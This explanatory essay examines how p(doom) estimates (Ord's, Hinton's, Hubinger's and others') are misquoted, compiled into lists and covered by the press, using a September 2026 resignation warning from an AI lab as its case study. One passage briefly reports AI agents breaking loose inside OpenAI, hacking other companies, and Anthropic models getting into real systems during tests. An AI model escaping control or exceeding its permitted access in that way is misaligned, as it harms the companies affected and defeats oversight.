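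People also change the outcome when they repeat Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, so his chance of extinction alone must be lower. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister defined extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act" and then gave Ord's one in six as the odds of it. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), also describes the figure as a probability of extinction, even though it quotes Ord's broader definition of existential risk in a footnote.

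### Hinton's two answers

Some reports put Hinton's estimate at 10%, others at 10–20%, and others at about 50%. The figures differ mostly because he has given different answers, not because anyone invented them.

In a recorded question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Hinton said he personally thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50%. He didn't usually say so, because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he considered 10–20% plausible.

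One person can honestly hold both views. Suppose Hinton's own reasoning gives 50%, the other people he respects average 5%, and he gives his own reasoning a quarter of the weight to allow for the chance that he is wrong. His overall estimate is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%.

News outlets generally report the lower of Hinton's two figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the higher one and correctly labels it as his personal estimate. Both quotations are accurate, but a reader who saw both could easily think Hinton had changed his mind.

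A figure may have changed meaning in this way in December 2024, when a BBC radio presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The Guardian's headline said that he had shortened the odds. The top of his range was twice his earlier figure, but Hinton apparently saw it as much the same answer.

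The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, has described Hinton's view in at least three ways. An early version of its *List of p(doom) values* explained his figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. A later version changed this to wiping out humanity in the next 20 years and dropped the condition about regulation. After that, PauseAI noted that Hinton had recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and had earlier mentioned 10%. A 50% chance of a good outcome leaves 50% for all other outcomes, including futures that are disappointing but far from doom.

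### From remarks to data

Once a remark is in a list, people can sort it, plot it or average it with others. The lists researchers seem to use most are PauseAI's and the one in Wikipedia's article on p(doom).

In May 2026, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warned that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time horizon. It also ranked the estimates alongside other dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and one or ten rounds of Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger has a 1 in 6 chance of killing you, and ten have an 84% chance if you spin the cylinder each time. Those odds follow from the number of chambers, and hospitals can count deaths from gunshot wounds. Putting opinions in the same ranking makes them look like measurements too. The page ends by inviting readers to join PauseAI, however high their own p(doom) is.

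PauseAI's list of p(doom) estimates includes a popular blogger, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and PauseAI's own founder. All three are also in the French version, Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists"). Wikipedia's list had 39 people in late 2026, including two technology journalists and a political live streamer. At least four of its estimates came from a single podcast about AI doom.

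Thirteen of the 39 people on the list, a third, gave 50% or more, not counting Hinton or those whose ranges merely reached 50%. In the 2022 survey, 9% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 50% or more. The dates and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but high estimates are clearly much more common on the list than in the survey.

The lists also mix medians and means. PauseAI's entry for machine-learning researchers was at first the 2022 median of 5%, and later became the 2023 mean, which was at least 14% on every version of the extinction question. Most of that rise came from the switch from median to mean. The same list gives a median for superforecasters, 0.38%, and a mean from 44 AI safety researchers in 2021.

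Some estimates on the lists are old, and some were hardly estimates to begin with. The table shows how five of them appear in two research papers, one by Growiec and Prettner and the other *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that drew on both lists and a separate survey.

| Person | Original remark | In the lists | In the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% in both; also "a confident 0%" in Growiec and Prettner |
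| Holden Karnofsky | Little sympathy for anyone who puts an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, if powerful AI comes soon | 10–90% (Wikipedia) | 50% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Paul Christiano | 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI; 22% for an AI takeover | 50% | About 50% in Growiec and Prettner; 46% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | More than 50% personally; 10–20% after considering other people's views | Both figures (Wikipedia); "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes (PauseAI) | 50% in Growiec and Prettner; 10–20% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
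| Shane Legg | Maybe 5%, maybe 50%, within a year of human-level AI (2011) | 5–50%, dated 2025 (Wikipedia) | 5–50%, as a current view, in Growiec and Prettner |

Karnofsky, who used to run a large charitable funder, was describing which opinions he found overconfident. Wikipedia's editors turned that into a range for his own p(doom), and the 50% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* looks like the midpoint of that range.

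LeCun's comparison with an asteroid also became a number, the 0.01% in the lists, and it isn't clear where that number came from. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, or 0.0001%, so a literal conversion would be a hundred times lower. According to Scribner, LeCun thinks any guess about doom is a wild one.

Legg gave his figure in an online interview in 2011, soon after co-founding the AI company DeepMind, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Wikipedia's list puts a 2025 date beside the figure, which appears to be the date an editor looked at the page. Growiec and Prettner then wrote, in the present tense, that Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist "quotes 5-50%". He might still agree with the figure, but the list isn't evidence that he does.

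An outdated job title also suggests that nobody has checked an entry for a while, though the estimate itself may still be current. In May 2026, PauseAI still listed Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission, which she had left in early 2025, and LeCun as working at Meta, although he had gone on to found another company.

### What researchers do with the lists

Growiec and Prettner use PauseAI's figures to illustrate an economic model of AI. In the model, doom requires powerful AI to arrive (with probability p₁) and take over (p₂). Its goals must then either be wrong from the start (p₃), or be right at first but go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct (p₄). So

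p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They choose 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 for Hinton, which gives about 48%, close to the 50% they took from the list. Matching his 10–20% estimate would have required quite different numbers. For instance, lowering the chance of a takeover from 0.9 to 0.3 gives 16%.

Growiec and Prettner point out that many combinations of their four probabilities produce the same p(doom), so a single figure can't show which combination a person has in mind. They get about 20% by setting all four probabilities to 0.5, and also by assuming that powerful AI is certain to arrive but will probably remain under human control. They state that these numbers are only illustrations and that readers shouldn't attribute them to Hinton or anyone else.

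Some of the estimates don't fit the model, which covers AI takeovers but not deliberate misuse by people. When Yoshua Bengio explained his 20% to Australia's ABC News in 2023, he included the chance that humans would turn AI against humanity. Christiano's 50% also covers more than takeovers, and his 22% would have been a better match. Growiec and Prettner say that Sam Altman has mentioned a risk of about 10–25%, but Shendruk and Wikipedia give only "more than 0%" for him.

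These mistakes probably do little harm to the paper's main conclusion. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk society should accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much it should pay to avoid that risk. They don't try to predict p(doom). They find that even a low chance of catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety, and correcting Hinton's figure wouldn't change that. The mistakes would matter much more if someone averaged the list and used the result as the best available forecast.

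*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, comes closer to treating the figures as evidence. It warns that many experts give no timeframe, but still calls the estimates "important inputs for prioritization and policy decisions". It also cites Wikipedia for the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4%, which it describes as a risk of extinction, leaving out disempowerment. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies an academic book, also advises caution about comparing estimates directly, but makes them easy to compare by plotting them all on one scale from 0% to 100%.

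A warning doesn't make the figures comparable. Researchers could instead record each person's exact words, with the date, outcome, horizon and conditions, and leave the number blank if the person never gave one. They would also need to separate personal views from those that already take other people's views into account, since averaging the two counts some opinions twice. The resulting list would be shorter and harder to plot.

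The introduction to Wikipedia's article on p(doom) now cites Growiec and Prettner's paper for its conclusion about spending on safety. The paper gives Hinton's p(doom) as 50%, citing PauseAI, but the PauseAI page attributes the "50-50" to a remark about good outcomes.

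## Podcasts, social media and the warning of September 2026

Podcasts supply many of the new figures in lists of p(doom) estimates. In September 2026 a much larger audience came across the idea through a few posts on X, and the most widely seen of them contained no number.

### The p(doom) question

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, regularly asks his guests, "What is your P(Doom)?" The question is convenient for a host because listeners can compare the reply with earlier guests' answers, and a producer can cut it into a clip that makes sense on its own.

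Some guests don't give a single number that suits a clip. Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube and has had millions of views, gives an estimate somewhere between 10% and 90%, according to Shapira's notes on their interview. Miles calls his uncertainty "hugely variable" and thinks the outcome depends heavily on how humanity responds. His answer makes a poor clip but is more informative than "50%", because listeners learn that he thinks people can still change the outcome.

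A long interview can also supply details that a headline leaves out. When Lex Fridman interviewed Roman Yampolskiy in June 2024, he asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation. Yampolskiy asked what time frame he meant, and Fridman chose a hundred years. Fridman also told his audience that the engineers he talks to mostly say 1–20%. Viewers therefore had an outcome, a time frame and a rough range of other estimates to consider alongside Yampolskiy's well-known figure of 99.99%.

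Doom Debates has even devoted an episode to whether such numbers mean anything. In it, Shapira responded to the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. The episode lasted more than 45 minutes, according to the timestamps on Play Podcasts, and about twelve of them were on whether AI risk is comparable to the risk of an asteroid impact. Shapira was responding to an interview on another podcast, so Kapoor wasn't there to reply, but a newspaper would rarely cover the question at a tenth of the episode's length.

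Far more people see a video's title than watch the video. YouTube lets channels test several thumbnails on viewers and picks the one that leads to the most viewing time. This favours striking pictures, but not ones that make people leave after ten seconds. Extinction isn't always the subject that draws the most viewers. When Yampolskiy appeared on The Diary of a CEO in September 2025, the title was about the only five jobs that would remain in 2030, even though he thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

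In April 2026 AI safety groups were signing up online creators to make content about the dangers of AI, according to an article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections*. Some of the groups wanted work on superintelligence to stop immediately.

### 8 to 17 September

Jacob Coxon published seven posts on X just after 5 p.m. in California on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he had never before spoken publicly about his fears or posted on X.

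In that post, Coxon announced his resignation and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He raised extinction in the third post, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, quoted the third post 83 minutes after it appeared, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

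On Wednesday Coxon gave interviews to Axios and to CNN's Anderson Cooper, and Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Among other employees of AI companies, Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes, but didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction".

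Coxon's interviews contained qualifications that his posts did not. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* appears to be a reprint of his interview with TIME. In it, he said that he left because AI development was speeding up and wasn't under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

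The reports began on Wednesday too. Tom's Hardware put the figure in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, as did the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面) in *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) was calmer. PBS's story came from the Associated Press. The version in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), doesn't mention 10% and reports only that two Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon.

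By Thursday the argument had reached politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Some critics questioned Coxon's experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. That fits his statement that he left two months before his shares would have vested, since Anthropic requires six months. Neither the six weeks nor the four months includes his time at OpenAI.

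Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon hadn't explained what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon did suggest in his sixth post that the answer might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but posts further down a thread get fewer readers. When Zeteo reproduced the third post on Thursday, it had 24 million views, while the first had about 150 million.

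Dario Amodei responded on Saturday with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and told CNN on Sunday that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing AI did not mean halting the training of new models.

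Most of the attention to the original post came very quickly. Axios counted more than 115 million views on Wednesday, and by Thursday the total was over 150 million. It was 169 million on Sunday and still 169 million when Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduced the post on the following Tuesday. Nearly nine-tenths of the views therefore came in about two days. (X can count several views from one person, so the Associated Press was probably wrong to report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.)

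The news coverage lasted longer. On 17 September, the American broadcaster Scripps was still explaining the idea to viewers in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026).

### How headlines reported the two posts

Coxon described what other people believe could happen by about 2030 and gave no number, while Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in 2036. Readers could easily mistake the two claims for one, because Hubinger began by calling Coxon correct and attached Coxon's post to his own.

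Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, instead gave Coxon's warning a longer time horizon. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) made it sound as though Coxon knew the date.

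| Where the claim appeared | Whose view it was | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's third post | The people building AI | The end of the decade | "Could", no number |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger, personally | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Tom's Hardware headline | An Anthropic safety researcher | In the next 10 years | More than 10% |
| 界面 headline | An Anthropic researcher | In the next ten years | More than 10% |
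| CBS News headline | An Anthropic researcher | No date | More than 10% |
| Chen's headline | Coxon | By 2030 | 10% |
| Williamson's headline | An Anthropic researcher | Within a decade | "Could", no number |
| The Information summary | Hubinger's company | Within a decade | "Could", no number |
| TMZ headline | Coxon | A date that he "reveals" | "Could", no number |

Hubinger's wording helps to explain the summary in The Information. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone and that "I" put the chance at over 10%. He was plausibly speaking for his colleagues about the general belief, but the number was his own, and Anthropic never gave 10% as a company forecast.

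The headlines in Tom's Hardware and from CBS News report a chance of more than 10% that AI "could" kill all humans. Read literally, that is the probability that extinction is possible, which is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it happens. Most readers probably ignored the "could", but it shows how easily someone can change what a probability means while quoting real words from the person who gave it.

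A Zeteo headline described nine AI experts as "warning it could kill us all very soon", but one of them, Wolfe, had said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. Among the critics, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, went furthest. He titled his response with the claim that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people, which presents a forecast as a threat.

Articles were often more accurate than their headlines. Chen's article, for example, listed Hubinger's estimate as a key point, with the right name and time horizon. Only people who opened the article would have seen the correct details.

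### Why this warning spread

An estimate of more than 10% was not new. Hinton and Musk had given similar figures for years, and surveys had found many people who agreed. The results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey eventually came out, apparently in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. The median was therefore at least 10%, compared with 5% on the main question in 2023, though the wording may have differed.

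Hubinger's claim was stronger than theirs because he meant the death of all humans and gave it a deadline of ten years. Still, it was unlikely to shock his colleagues in the field. In November 2025 he had published an essay on the forum LessWrong called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a title close to the second half of his famous post. Most of the essay's readers already followed the subject.

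Coxon's first post doesn't contain the number, so the number can't be the direct reason the post had 169 million views. Axios said the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it, and his post may have sent people back to Coxon's. The total view counts don't show whether that happened, though hourly counts might.

| Post | Probability given | Views | Replies per million views | Likes per million views |
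|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | None | 169 million | 118 | 4,700 |
| Coxon on the end of the decade | None | 24.1 million | 55 | 4,900 |
| Hubinger's reply | More than 10% | 40.2 million | 116 | 1,400 |
| Wolfe's reply to Hubinger | Says he doesn't know | 0.5 million | 162 | 2,900 |

Hubinger's post got more views than the Coxon post it quoted. Relative to its views, it also got twice as many replies, but less than a third as many likes. A probability gives people something to dispute, though many may simply have been angry with Hubinger. Zeteo's journalists asked whether it wasn't his job to come up with a plan.

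Hubinger's post had about 80 times as many views as Wolfe's, in which Wolfe admitted that he didn't have a probability. People may prefer to pass on numbers, but the comparison is weak evidence of this because Wolfe was also replying hours later and had a less senior job.

Two earlier warnings from insiders reached far fewer people than Coxon's. When Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, his post had 6.1 million views, about one twenty-eighth of Coxon's audience, although Leike was more senior. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Many people still thought Coxon's warning spread because it came from inside the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) argued that Hubinger's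 figure was newsworthy because of who gave it, whether or not it was right.

paddo thinks the replies made the difference. Leike's and Sharma's colleagues mostly stayed silent, whereas Coxon's agreed with him in public within hours. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold an opinion start to express it once they see that others share it. That explains the behaviour of the employees well. It is less clear that millions of strangers shared the first post because of what a few researchers had written underneath.

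The plain wording probably helped. "Gambling with our lives" and "kill all humans" need no explanation, while many people outside a technology company would have to think for a moment about Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was also fairly plain, though.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes this partly to the fact that "fear sells". The evidence that fear generally sells is weak, since Upworthy headlines with more fear words got slightly fewer clicks. Lambert's other explanation is better. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thinks the events of 2026 had dried the ground out.

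There were many such events that summer. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) list the main ones in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book came out. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, and in July they hacked other companies. At the end of July OpenAI began to explain what had happened, and in August outsiders learned that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during tests. People who had read about these incidents had a reason to take Coxon seriously that Leike's readers didn't have in 2024. Lambert also mentions OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which the company published on the day Coxon resigned.

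People had also become more hostile to the AI industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg cites polls in which a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was resigning. By September, 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity prices. Someone who resents a nearby data centre may share a post that accuses AI companies of recklessness, even if they have no opinion about superintelligence.

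An open letter from July 2026 may be the most useful comparison. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. They had far more seniority between them than Coxon, and they published the letter just after an AI security incident, when the public was already turning against the industry. Yet Lichtenberg thinks it had far less effect. That suggests that insiders and incidents weren't enough by themselves, and that Coxon had more impact partly because he wrote bluntly and had given something up. As one person, he was also easier for CNN to put on television than a group of 1,100 signatories.

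Anthropic's coming share sale gave financial journalists a reason to cover the story, and gave people who already suspected a marketing stunt a reason to talk about it. Axios reported that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion. The sale probably widened the coverage but seems unlikely to have started it, because the first post doesn't mention money.

Coxon also had help with publicity. The Wall Street Journal had arranged an exclusive story with him, which appeared 18 minutes before his thread, according to sceptics whom paddo cites. They also found that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared his first post within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety groups to publicise it. On the same day, Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI. This may all have given the post a strong start, but such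 arrangements are normal, and Lambert doesn't believe that anyone involved expected the response it got.

Luck could account for much of the rest. Posts spread in rounds, as people share them with others who share them again, so small advantages multiply. If each viewer of one post brings in 40% more new viewers than each viewer of another, its audience in the tenth round will be about 29 times as large (1.4^10 ≈ 28.9). Coxon's post could therefore have been only moderately more interesting than Leike's, rather than 28 times as interesting, or an account with a huge following might have shared it at the right moment.

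Lichtenberg connects this to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible, so they repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. This can happen to both true and false claims, so the size of the audience is no evidence about whether Coxon and Hubinger are right.

The incidents and the hostility to AI companies seem the most important causes, because they would have helped almost any warning in September 2026 and were largely missing when Leike resigned. Public agreement from serving employees probably comes next. But this is a judgement about a single case, chosen because it had already gone viral, in which nearly every possible cause was present at once. To separate the causes, one would have to collect all the resignations and warnings, including those nobody noticed, and record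 how blunt each was, whether colleagues backed it, whether it included a number and what else was in the news.

### October to December

The attention created demand for arguments about AI doom. In early autumn the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of such warnings, to a public debate. Alexander (2026) writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that podcasters, debating societies and influencers filled his inbox with offers to host the debate before Pinker had accepted.

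Pinker declined, saying that debating in person is confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. Alexander agreed about that, and they argued in long open letters instead. In late November, Pinker (2026) was still arguing for separating AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* An essay that long can examine the reasons behind an estimate more carefully than most interviews, but it is much harder to turn into a clip.

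People worried about AI continued to voice their concerns on podcasts. Zvi (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned, went on Dwarkesh Patel's show in November to warn about how soon AI might become powerful enough to overthrow governments. Zvi published that note on 19 November, the day Anthropic's share sale went ahead despite the warning.

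## Does coverage favour the most extreme estimators?

In September 2026, most reporters looking for an alarming estimate of the chance of human extinction used Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", although Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% was also available. This doesn't fit the common complaint that the media give the most attention to the gloomiest estimators, but it doesn't refute it, since Hubinger's job at Anthropic may have drawn reporters to him despite his lower estimate.

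If reporters prefer high numbers, those with the highest estimates should get the most coverage among people of similar standing. And when one person has given several figures, reporters should quote the highest.

If reporters care more about who is speaking than about the estimate, a Nobel laureate or an employee of a leading AI company should get coverage whatever estimate they give, or even if they give none, while an unknown blogger who says 99% should get very little.

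If reporters look for conflict, we would expect them to pair someone who puts the chance of extinction near 100% with someone who puts it near zero, and to ignore the people in between. They would then rarely report survey medians, because a median is by definition in the middle of the responses.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and different kinds of article could follow different rules.

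### How much AI coverage concerns extinction

Nobody seems to have counted how often the press quotes each p(doom) estimate. Researchers have instead measured how often news stories present AI as dangerous and which dangers they mention.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most popular free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. A computer program labelled the kinds of situation, or "frames", in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images contains a "Warning" frame, with the artists as the speaker. The researchers picked out the frames connected with danger, a broad group that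 included deception, weapons and crime.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave it more chances to include a word like "risk". If every mention had the same independent chance of coming with a danger frame, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share to about 47%.

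Other results from the same study are more convincing. Danger frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, an increase of about a quarter, and the share of "Warning" frames tripled. Two people read 400 of the danger sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT (35% for one reader, 31% for the other) and in about two thirds of those from afterwards (64% and 67.5%).

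Much of the new worry was about fraud, cheating and other misuse of chatbots. Mentions of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences about danger. Some of those may have been about extinction, but Ryazanov and colleagues didn't count extinction separately.

A tripling of warnings doesn't show that reporters had begun to favour people with higher estimates, because an article can warn of extinction without quoting a probability, or calmly list a p(doom) of 99.99%. Brown's summary for Scripps, for example, told readers that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade but gave no probability. The articles also stop at the end of May 2023, the month in which many leading AI scientists signed a statement calling for extinction risk to be treated as a global priority.

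A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), did count existential risk. It covered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to find the articles that reported harms from AI and to sort those harms by type. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk, which in this study included loss of control over AI and AI working against human interests.

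| Type of risk | Share of the articles that reported harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

That comes to about 1,180 articles on existential risk. They make up only 2.8% of all the AI articles in the study, assuming the articles GPT-4o screened out reported no harms.

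The shares are rough because the model made many mistakes. Allaham and colleagues kept only the types of risk for which it found at least 70% of the cases human readers had found. For some of those types, more than a third of the cases it flagged didn't match the human readers' labels, although many of its alternative labels were plausible. The researchers also failed to collect about three quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. But the error would have to be very large for the true share to be close to a majority rather than 7%.

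Existential risks were slightly more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team covering six countries, found a similar difference. It gives no separate share for extinction, because one of its seven risk types combines extinction with ordinary technical failures. This combined type appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that reported harms. Within it, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones tended to write about flaws such as chatbots' crude guardrails.

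The evidence for a political difference is fairly weak. Right-leaning outlets published only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, and the researchers gave examples of the contrast instead of counting how often it appeared. The two studies also used the same news database for the same period, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Extinction was a small part of the coverage of AI's harms up to late 2024, but surely a larger part in September 2026. Neither study recorded which estimators the articles quoted, so they can't show whether journalists chose people for their high estimates or for their prominence.

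### Whose figures made the news in September 2026

A handful of stories about the September warning give some idea of whose figures reporters used, and four of them concentrated on Hubinger. CBS News, The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) and a BBC report that readers shared through Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) all put his estimate at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* on the San Francisco news site SFist, gave it as 10%.

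Two others reported the views of better-known people. Chivers (2026) covered Paul Christiano's in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, for the news site Semafor. 董 summarised Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

The table shows the main figures from these six stories, Brown's summary and the top of Zeteo's list of nine experts. It also includes all the odds in Scribner's explainer for Axios.

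| Story | Person | Chance of extinction or doom |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Hubinger | More than 10% |
| The News International | Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade |
| BBC report, via Slashdot | Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade |
| Maxwell | Hubinger | 10% within ten years |
| 董 | Hinton | 10% within ten years is not unreasonable |
| 董 | Bengio | No number |
| Chivers | Christiano | "Meaningful risk" of losing control, no number |
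| Brown | People in the AI industry | "Could", no number |
| Zeteo | Coxon | "Could", no number |
| Scribner | Yampolskiy | 99.99% |
| Scribner | Musk | Around 20% |
| Scribner | Amodei | 10–25% |
| Scribner | Hinton | 10–20% |
| Scribner | LeCun | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, no number |

The sample is only illustrative, because it isn't random, all nine stories followed the same warning, and Hubinger's figure was bound to dominate. Still, eight of the nine percentages in the table are 10%, "more than 10%" or between 10% and 25%. The ninth, which is above 95%, appears in a list.

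Figures above 95% seem to appear mainly in lists, podcasts and specialist writing. Yampolskiy explained his on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "over 95%" was in the list in Shendruk's newsletter. Neither man was central to the news stories in the sample, though both had for years given much higher numbers than Hubinger.

Judging by the headlines, Hubinger's employer mattered more to the press than his estimate. All four headlines about him included "Anthropic", and none included his name. Most readers had probably never heard of him, so he was newsworthy because he was an insider. Jacob Coxon, who was even less well known, got enormous coverage without giving a probability.

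Gold, an engineer who helped to launch the social network Bluesky, thinks journalists are wrong to be impressed by insiders' estimates. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Gold argues that most non-technical people hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction. According to 董, Bengio said that scientists at AI companies often notice a model's risks months before the public can use it. That is a good reason to report what insiders have seen, but a weaker reason to trust their percentages.

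Older studies also suggest that the press concentrates on a few prominent people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite Brennen and others' analysis of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Academics got less attention than industry experts. In Ryazanov and colleagues' own data, the statement and leadership frames became more common after ChatGPT, probably because reporters were quoting more experts, executives and politicians.

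A fairer test of the preference for high numbers is to look at people who have given more than one, because their standing is then the same for each figure. Hinton has said that his personal estimate is above 50%, yet news outlets usually print his 10–20%. Christiano once gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but the summary of Chivers's story used the words "meaningful risk". An outlet that simply wanted the highest available number would have chosen differently in both cases. (The lower figure was also Hinton's most recent, so reporters may just have wanted something up to date.)

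Small errors in the stories also went both ways. Hubinger's estimate was more than one in ten, but Maxwell dropped the "more than" and Scribner opened by calling it a "non-zero chance". Other errors overstated the danger. 董's summary said that Hinton put the risk above 10%, when he had only told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable. Chivers's headline was about extinction, whereas Christiano was warning of an irreversible loss of control, which people could survive.

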